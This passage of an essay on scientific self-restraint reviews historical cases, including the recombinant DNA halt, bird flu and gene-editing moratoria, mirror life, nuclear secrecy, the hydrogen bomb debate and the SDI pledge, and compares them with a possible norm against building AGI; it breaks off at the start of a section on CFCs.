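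In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to other DNA and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg asked other colleagues for their opinions and that autumn postponed putting the hybrid into bacteria. No rule required this, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not be certain that his staff would be safe.

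By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a convenient way of combining DNA from different organisms. Researchers who heard about it at a conference that June voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help. He called a one-day meeting in April 1974, where the geneticist Norton Zinder reportedly said that if the group had any guts, it would tell people not to do the experiments.

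In a July letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also urged caution with other animal DNA and called for a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

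Boyer and Cohen were among the eleven signatories, so some of the people best able to do the experiments had promised not to. Their colleagues therefore learned both what leading biologists thought others should do and what those biologists would do themselves. Bicchieri considers both kinds of expectation necessary for a norm.

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that the halt was "universally observed", although it dismayed many scientists. Both had helped to organise the response, and nobody inspected laboratories, so this claim rests partly on their word. But there are other reasons to believe that most people complied. One of the signatories had described the recommendations to European researchers two months before publication, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the audience generally agreed. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent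 hundreds of colleagues a memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun. Scientists also gain credit for a discovery only by publishing it, so anyone who broke the halt could not have claimed credit without revealing that they had broken it.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the halt to end without the strict rules that one working group had proposed. On the third evening, lawyers described how researchers might be sued and how government agencies might take charge of their work. Fredrickson reports that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, but they included Watson and another signer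 of the letter, Cohen, who protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

A new NIH committee adopted the statement the following day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Until then, the warning had worked for about seven months without any rules to enforce it. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, which matched each type of experiment to a level of protection. At the highest level, researchers had to pass through airlocks and shower before leaving. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Politicians proposed laws to control the research, but none passed. NIH paid for most of the work and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules, but it had no such power over privately funded researchers.

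In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH rules by putting the rat gene for insulin into bacteria using material that NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the result when they realised their mistake, and later repeated the experiment with certified bacteria (Harvard Crimson, 1977). They announced their success in May without mentioning the first attempt, and the breach was in the news only months later. A similar breach of the 1974 halt could also have escaped notice, so "universally observed" may be too strong.

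NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, as researchers found that the dangers were much smaller than they had feared. Berg and Singer write that by 1995 biologists had done millions of experiments, most of them unregulated, without a documented hazard to public health. The halt had delayed two types of experiment by some months, and a meeting was already planned to decide when they could resume. The halt is good evidence that scientists will postpone valuable work when respected colleagues ask them to, but nobody had asked them to give up the work permanently.

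### Altered bird flu

By 2012 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Tokyo and Wisconsin, had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that advisers to the US government asked the researchers to delay publication, for fear that someone would use the details to make a weapon.

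In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on work that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and on experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they still defended the research as safe and important. They paused because of the "intense public debate", so disapproval changed what these researchers did even though the critics had not convinced them.

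The researchers extended the pause and ended it a year after it began, when they judged that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. No signatory is known to have broken it. The pause gave critics a year to argue for better safeguards, but the researchers had never agreed that the work was wrong, and they resumed it once they thought the debate had gone on long enough.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous or transmissible. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review proposals one by one. Unlike the voluntary halt, the funding pause affected researchers who had not signed it, but only those who needed US public money.

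The present policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is stricter. Issued on 20 July, it forbids federal funding for research that makes a germ more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent board must first review any proposal that might have such a result. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed rules, and a suspension ordered in 2025 continues until they do. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organisations would require new legislation. For now, the government can only encourage laboratories without federal funding to adopt similar checks, and warn them that refusing may count against them if they later apply for it.

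After 14 years of argument, the government has restricted gain-of-function research, but many microbiologists still object. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of banning research that could help detect and treat disease.

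### Heritable gene editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the meeting. *Trust in Science* observes that the debate followed much the same course as the one over recombinant DNA, from private conversations to a published appeal and then a conference.

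The first known violation of the norm came three years after it was set. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had secretly edited when they were embryos to protect them from HIV. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, criticism was almost universal, and specialists pointed out that doctors could already prevent a father from passing HIV to his children without editing genes. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

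His colleagues agreed that he had done wrong but disagreed about what should happen next. The organisers of a second summit, held in Hong Kong days after the announcement, said that trials were still too risky but that it was time to define a responsible path towards them. In 2019 a group including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of the CRISPR editing tool, called for a moratorium on heritable editing. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that the group continued to support laboratory research and the editing of cells that patients do not pass on to their children. In May 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year international moratorium.

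By then, three American startups were considering using edited embryos in pregnancies, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that the company's scientists were testing gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos, and that Tie hoped to persuade the public that preventing inherited disease was worth the risk. Using edited embryos to create babies is illegal in the United States.

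Benson-Tilsen is one of the people trying to lift this taboo, although he would like a stronger one against AGI. In June 2025 his Berkeley Genomics Project brought together about 100 people, including scientists, investors and parents, to discuss changing the genes and traits of future children. They could find approval there for work that most specialists condemn. If a fairly small community can protect people from the disapproval of mainstream geneticists, AI companies with thousands of employees can presumably do the same.

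The norm is also losing part of its justification. Scientists had opposed gene-edited babies largely because older editing tools could damage an embryo's chromosomes. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that two teams have now edited human embryos far more precisely. Amander Clark, a biologist who was not involved, considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier but now thinks it might one day be possible to prevent disease this way. Other researchers say large obstacles remain. But a warning based on present dangers becomes weaker whenever someone reduces those dangers, and some companies will work hard to do so. Similarly, many AI developers say they will solve AGI's safety problems before they build it.

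### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants.

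Biologists were at first enthusiastic about mirror organisms. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis thought they would be safe to work with because they would not interact with the rest of life. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that this separation made them dangerous. They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence of safety, and that funders not support attempts. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis, set out in a 299-page report, changed their minds. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her work towards a mirror cell.

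This resembles what Benson-Tilsen hopes for from AI researchers. Experts who wanted to build mirror life examined the danger, changed their minds and said so publicly. They seem to have given up their plans because they believed the danger was real, before any public disapproval could reach them. The biologist John Glass said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Some scientists would still like more attention to the benefits. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* describes the field as an exciting opportunity and a serious risk, and criticizes the discussion for focusing mostly on danger.

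They did not have to give up anything they could have finished soon. The group estimated in *Science* that mirror life was at least ten years away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates ten to 30 years. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so the norm against making one has not faced its main test. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a Homeland Security News Wire summary of a study by the policy research institute RAND, warns that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the concerns or think they can control the risks. It also reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell.

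The scientists who wrote the *Science* article set up a fund for further discussion, and researchers have since met in several countries, including Japan and Singapore. The firmest decision so far is another footnote to the American policy of July 2026, which counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. It came 19 months after the warning and, as with bird flu, does not bind private laboratories. RAND recommends that the United States work with China on shared restraint, because a ban among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

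### How much the warnings did by themselves

The first months of the recombinant DNA halt are the best evidence that a warning can change behavior without rules. Scientists stopped experiments they wanted to do and could have done, though no funder had yet told them to. But they knew the government might step in if they failed to control themselves, so fear of regulation probably helped. Berg and Singer count avoiding restrictive national legislation as a success.

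Fear of the government may have mattered more in the bird flu case, because the researchers did not share the critics' view of the danger and several depended on government funding. Their year-long pause shows only that outside pressure can make scientists wait.

The effects of law and disapproval are hardest to separate in gene editing. Hunt counts 70 countries whose laws reflect the view that heritable editing is too dangerous. A scientist in one of those countries who decides not to make edited babies may respect the norm, fear prison or know that no hospital would help. The norm did not stop He Jiankui. People founded the American startups and hired scientists despite wide condemnation, but those companies still face a legal barrier to producing an edited baby.

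In the mirror-life case, Adamala and others changed course before any rule required it, so the funding ban cannot explain their decision. The ban may matter more for people who are not convinced by these scientists' arguments.

The warnings also helped produce some of the rules. NIH adopted the Asilomar statement within a day, and the American government probably would not have mentioned mirror organisms in 2026 if biologists had not warned about them. A warning may therefore have a large effect even if most researchers would have ignored it, as long as someone with money or legal power acts on it.

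### What made restraint easier, and whether AI is similar

The table compares the four cases with AGI on the conditions that seem to have helped or hindered restraint.

| Work | Who could do it | Commercial reward | Funders' control | Substitutes | How clear the forbidden act was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small group of leading laboratories | Years away | Strong, through NIH | Most other DNA experiments | Clear: two listed types |
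| Altered H5N1 | A few specialist laboratories | Small | Strong in the US | Other kinds of flu research | Fairly clear, but results are hard to predict |
| Heritable gene editing | Many laboratories, with a fertility clinic | Growing | Weak over private companies | Embryo screening for many diseases | Very clear: starting a pregnancy |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Small for organisms, larger for molecules | Strong over public research | Mirror molecules made without an organism | Clear at the end, less so on the way |
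| AGI | A handful of companies, with others months behind | Very large and immediate | Weak, because investors want AGI | AI built for particular tasks | Unclear, because abilities grow gradually |

A single laboratory can break a norm, so a violation is more likely when there are more laboratories. There are few AI developers, which should make a norm against building AGI easier to maintain. But several of them exist to build AGI, so each of these is far more likely to go ahead than a typical biology laboratory was to edit a baby.

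As with recombinant DNA and mirror life, some of the warnings about AI come from people who helped create the field. Berg and his colleagues, however, stopped the experiments they warned about. Some AI researchers have done something similar by resigning, while others continue to build the technology they warn about.

The largest difference between these cases and AI is money. In 1974 a biologist who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but hardly anyone stood to lose much money. Berg and Singer note that the number of useful products rose steadily only from the mid-1980s. NIH could enforce the rules because most researchers needed its grants and it didn't need to profit from their work. AI companies depend on investors and customers, most of whom want more capable models. Gene editing is becoming more like AI in this respect as private money enters the field, and the norm looks weakest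 there.

Biologists can heed a warning without abandoning their careers when they have alternatives to the dangerous work. During the 1974 halt they could continue nearly all their other research, and drug makers can use mirror molecules without creating a mirror bacterium. An AI company could likewise build systems for particular tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. But its best-selling products are general models, and each improvement to them may also be a step towards AGI, so a company that wanted to avoid such steps would have to forgo better products.

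The prohibited act is much harder to define for AGI than for gene editing, where everyone can tell whether a woman is pregnant with an edited embryo. Mirror life poses the most similar problem, because biologists who agree not to create a mirror organism still have to decide which useful mirror molecules would bring them too close to creating one. AI developers would face this kind of decision with every new model. Aguirre's proposed caps on computing power would give them a definite limit, but computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do. The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 agreed on broad principles but didn't list experiments to postpone.

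Biologists could also learn fairly easily what their colleagues were doing, because they published their methods and swapped materials. AI companies keep their methods secret and can profit from a model without explaining how they made it. A company that secretly broke an agreement could therefore gain from it for months, whereas a biologist in 1974 would have gained nothing until they published the work.

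The four cases also differ in how much damage one defector could do. He Jiankui's experiment put a few children at risk, and the norm could survive it, since other scientists could condemn the experiment and prosecutors could act. RAND's researchers think that responding afterward would not work for mirror life, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If the people who warn about AGI are right, the same is true of AGI. But companies are already competing to build AGI, while a few laboratories are working toward mirror life, which is at least several years away.

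## Whether physicists' warnings have stopped weapons programmes

A biologist who paused an experiment risked losing a discovery to a colleague, while physicists who considered not working on nuclear weapons had to worry that Hitler or Stalin might get them first. AI developers describe their position as similar to the physicists', though the rivals they name are usually other companies and China.

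### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, began to wonder whether a chain reaction could release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron broke a nucleus and freed two more neutrons, each of those could break another nucleus, and so on. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

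In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons can split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

By mid-March the physicists' experiments had shown that each split nucleus releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. As they were finishing their papers, German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

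Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists outside the dictatorships would send papers to journals to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Physicists would then have lost much less by keeping quiet. Two leading British physicists promised their support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the most eminent of these physicists, went along with the plan although he doubted it could work.

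In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie rejected the proposal. His team had already published the news that fission releases neutrons, and in April he cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". He disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that anyone could keep private copies out of German hands. He also needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and an American news release had just wrongly reported that the Washington group had made his discovery first.

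The French team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to the secrecy pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February, two days after Szilard first did, but did not mention secrecy. In Bicchieri's terms, the French had no reason to expect that others would follow the rule.

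One laboratory's refusal ended the plan. The Columbia physicists released their papers, and on 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

### The graphite measurement

Szilard kept trying after the war began. In February 1940 he held back his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. That spring he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons. This meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could be used in a reactor to slow neutrons so that they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to keep the measurement secret.

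Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. His caution is sensible, because even with a working reactor Germany would still have had to produce plutonium in quantity and design a bomb, and nobody can tell whether it would have done so.

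By the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided what to hold back. He promised to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. The government took no part. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main physics laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that they were now "essentially on a war basis".

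This restraint lasted and may have mattered a great deal. But the physicists had agreed only not to help Germany, not to stop working on fission themselves, and many of them went on to build a bomb out of the same fear that had led them to keep quiet.

### From the Einstein letter to Rotblat's departure

Leo Szilard's first plan for secrecy failed, and in the summer of 1939, within months of proposing it, he helped write a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes the letter as encouraging the United States to begin building an atomic bomb. The letter is the clearest case of a warning that helped draw a government into building a weapon, though its effect was slow. It led to a government committee on uranium, which was still almost inactive in April 1940. The Manhattan Project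 came later, and Szilard worked on it as chief physicist of its Chicago laboratory.

Fear of a German atomic bomb started the Manhattan Project. By late 1944 a German bomb seemed unlikely, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project for that reason. Nearly all the other scientists stayed. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that virtually no scientist challenged the bomb's development before Germany's defeat, and that few opposed its use on Japan even afterwards. By then the work involved fundamental questions in physics and plans for larger weapons after the war.

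### The hydrogen bomb: advice not to build

In 1949, some of the people who had built the atomic bomb advised the American government not to build the hydrogen bomb. This is the closest historical case to a body of top researchers warning against AGI.

A hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, which releases energy. Nobody yet knew how to make one work, and few had tried. Edward Teller, its most persistent advocate, recalled that three senior physicists had spent a combined total of about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949. The Soviet Union then tested its first atomic bomb, three years earlier than planners at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had expected. Ernest Lawrence and Teller began to campaign for an all-out effort to build the Super.

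The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed Los Alamos during the war. On 21 October he wrote that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, opposed it on moral grounds, and by 30 October all eight members present, including Oppenheimer, opposed it too. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, believed that without Conant the committee might well have favoured the bomb. Conant was respected and spoke first, which seems to have freed several others to voice their doubts.

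The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, with no upper limit except the difficulty of delivering it. The committee recommended studying how to make more material for atomic bombs and adapting those bombs for battlefield use, and it did not ask the country to disarm. One member, the physicist Lee DuBridge, later calculated that about thirty atomic bombs could replace a hydrogen bomb against any realistic target.

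All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon, and attached two statements to the report. Oppenheimer, Conant, DuBridge and three others signed the majority annex, arguing that a hydrogen bomb should never be produced because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American effort would not deter a Soviet one, and that America could retaliate comparably with its atomic bombs if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb. They also thought America could set an example by holding back.

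Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi wrote the minority annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in pledging not to develop it. No country could be sure its design worked without exploding it, and they thought other countries would probably detect the explosion.

In terms of the earlier game, the majority believed America was better off holding back whatever its rival did. Fermi and Rabi thought each side should hold back if the other did, and that each could find out whether the other had. Galison and Bernstein point out that neither group properly explained its position. If atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, as both annexes stated, it is unclear why a Soviet hydrogen bomb should have released America from its pledge.

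Oppenheimer later tried to present his advice as less absolute. But he conceded under questioning at his 1954 security hearing that the majority annex had opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

### Truman's decision and the physicists' reply

In November the Commission voted three to two against the bomb. But President Truman had the final say, and the advisers he trusted most on it were focused on the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon when America had none. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

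Truman also forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss the matter in public. This silenced most of the strongest opponents, who were advisers. Scientists outside the government could still speak, and Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued publicly for the bomb.

On 31 January 1950 Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb after a seven-minute meeting. In a poll taken that week, 73 percent supported him and 18 percent did not. Some opponents believed an open debate could have changed the outcome, and the polls give that view a little support. In January the public was almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March 68 percent wanted to, though most expected the attempt to fail. Galison and Bernstein nevertheless consider Truman's decision virtually inevitable, given his inclinations and the pressure from Congress.

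Three days after the announcement, twelve prominent physicists made a public statement at the end of an American Physical Society meeting in New York. They included Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, and Victor Weisskopf, who had helped with Szilard's campaign. They called the bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and asked the United States to pledge never to use it first, but they did not ask physicists to refuse to build it.

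Some physicists refused anyway, and their refusals hurt the project for a few months. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained in March about the lack of enthusiasm among Oppenheimer, Bethe, Weisskopf "and others whom they influence". Julian Schwinger, a leading theorist at Harvard, would not come, but Bradbury thought he might if Conant told him it was appropriate. Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". Teller told a congressional aide that the committee members' attitude was a serious obstacle to recruiting.

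Bradbury and Teller may have exaggerated, since they wanted Washington to put pressure on the committee. But they were writing privately to officials, and Bradbury named the people he could not recruit. Oppenheimer had only stayed neutral on the project since Truman's decision, but that was enough to make able people hesitate. Benson-Tilsen predicts this effect when respected researchers disapprove of a project, and here it occurred even though the President had ordered the work and most of the public approved.

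Disapproval also hurt the bomb's opponents. Conant lost an election for president of the National Academy of Sciences that spring, and a chemist who supported the bomb told the FBI he had helped defeat Conant. In 1954 the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance.

### Why the opponents came back

Bethe had told Bradbury in February that the weapon was morally wrong and that he would not work on it, but might reconsider if war broke out. War began in Korea in June, and Bethe and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to consult, about five months after Truman's decision. Bethe still hoped to find that the bomb was impossible. Fermi, who had called it evil in any light, went to Los Alamos to work on the calculations with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam.

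For a while it seemed Bethe might be right, because Ulam's work showed that Teller's original design would be hard to ignite. Then in 1951 Teller and Ulam found a design in which an atomic bomb strongly compresses the fusion fuel. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* says Oppenheimer then reversed his position, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build a hydrogen bomb too. He gave another reason at his hearing, calling the new programme "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about it.

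Until 1951, a physicist could decline to work on the hydrogen bomb both because it was wrong and because it would probably fail. The Teller-Ulam design left only the moral objection, and Soviet scientists could presumably find the same solution. AI researchers who oppose AGI partly because they think present methods will never produce it could lose their technical objection in the same way.

The United States tested the design on 1 November 1952, destroying an island in the Pacific, according to the National Security Archive. That was 33 months after Truman's decision and well within the committee's five years. It is impossible to tell whether the reluctance of early 1950 delayed the test. The project needed a new idea, and more theorists might have found it sooner or might have spent the time improving a design that could not work.

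The committee was better at judging the danger than at influencing policy. In Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, later examined what might have happened if America had held back and the Soviet Union had not. The article's summary calls the committee's advice "basically correct". Going first may also have helped the Soviet Union. A 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that fallout from the 1952 American test may well have shown Soviet scientists that the secret was compression. British scientists learned this from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955.

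### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Two years later the Pentagon was recruiting university scientists for it. Four physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge to "neither solicit nor accept" SDI money. Unlike the 1950 statement, the pledge committed its signers to a course of action.

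Physics Today reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986. They included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Science for the People, a magazine sympathetic to the campaign, counted more than 7,000 signers in the United States and 12,000 worldwide by 1988. AI researchers have never agreed so broadly to refuse a kind of work.

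Many signers gave up little. James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, said that the vast majority worked in fields of no use to it. Physicists who would never have applied for the programme's money gave up nothing by refusing it. A few people gave up much more. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day, and Richard Ruquist left a lucrative job with a defence contractor after 27 years in military research.

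Scientists at government and industrial laboratories petitioned Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, rather than pledging not to work on it. About 2,100 signed the petition. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories, one of the first signers, explained that for them such a pledge would be "the same as saying you want to quit your job".

Despite the pledge, the programme's office received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them. But the programme may have lost some of the best people. General James Abrahamson, the director, admitted that year that the campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. According to Science for the People, Ionson's answer was that two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one.

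Congress slowed the programme more clearly. Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* reported that Congress granted $3.5 billion of the $4.8 billion requested for 1987, and would probably grant at most $3.9 billion of the $5.4 billion requested for 1988. Reagan complained that such cuts had set the work back by one to two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Demands That Congress Keep ‘Star Wars’ Alive*. The signers wrote in their pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, that they hoped to persuade Congress, so they could reasonably claim some of the credit.

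The boycott's organisers could not claim all the credit for the cuts. The Los Angeles Times' *Budget Limits ‘Star Wars,’ Pentagon Says* shows that spending limits were already delaying research in October 1985, months before the organisers announced their totals. By 1987 Congress also had an American Physical Society study, which concluded that it would take at least ten years just to find out whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defence. A congressional aide who followed the issue could not tell how much the boycott had contributed. Even after the cuts, the programme's budget was more than three times its 1983 level of $980 million.

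SDI was also easier to refuse than the hydrogen bomb had become by 1951, because SDI never had a working design and most experts thought it would fail. In a 1986 poll, 98 percent of National Academy of Sciences members in the relevant fields believed SDI could not effectively defend the population.

### Rivals and replacements

The largest withdrawal of physicists from weapons work came in 1946, and it was not a protest. Bethe recalls in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* that the theoretical division at Los Alamos shrank that year from more than thirty scientists to eight. Those who left felt they had done their duty in the war and wanted to go back to teaching and pure research. Their departure left the laboratory very weak, which shows that a government can run short of experts if enough of them leave at once.

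The Los Alamos division recovered for two reasons. First, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and Bethe thought this did as much as anything to make many of his colleagues willing to return, at least part-time. Second, the universities were training far more physicists than before the war. By 1954 the division had more than fifty members, and Bethe credits the teaching that he and others had left Los Alamos to do. An AI company that lost most of its researchers might recover in a similar way, by hiring graduates and rehiring former staff alarmed by a rival.

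### Weapons work that scientists helped to limit

In 1957, 18 of West Germany's most prominent scientists publicly refused to take part in any work on atomic weapons. Science for the People credits them with completely killing a government bomb project. That probably overstates their effect, because West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. But the government had less reason to override the scientists because the country had few experts to replace them and could rely on American weapons for protection.

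Scientists also campaigned against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive fallout worldwide. The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of their signatures. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Congressman George Brown later said that the scientists' opposition had led to the treaty, and gave them similar credit for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He said this while praising the SDI pledge, and he left out other causes, such as the fright that the Cuban missile crisis gave the American and Soviet governments in 1962.

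Even so, the test ban is the best evidence here that scientists can help bring about restraint between enemies, and it lasted. It also required much less of governments than the committee had asked for in 1949. Both superpowers kept their bombs and went on improving them with underground tests. Each could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, as Fermi and Rabi had expected, so neither had to trust the other to comply. Training a more capable AI model produces no such obvious signal, so a similar agreement on AI would need another way to check compliance, such as the reporting of computing power that Aguirre proposes.

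## Whether experts and staff have changed what technology companies do

Biologists and weapons physicists worked mostly with public money, so they seldom got rich by ignoring a warning. But a company that keeps selling a product after scientists condemn it still earns money from it, and may also win customers from rivals that stop selling it.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Almost nothing breaks them down near the ground, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then reacts with ozone (O₃):

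Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of each reaction cycle, so it can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, which meant the damage would continue long after production stopped.

DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont officials promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, the company asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research. A spokesman warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

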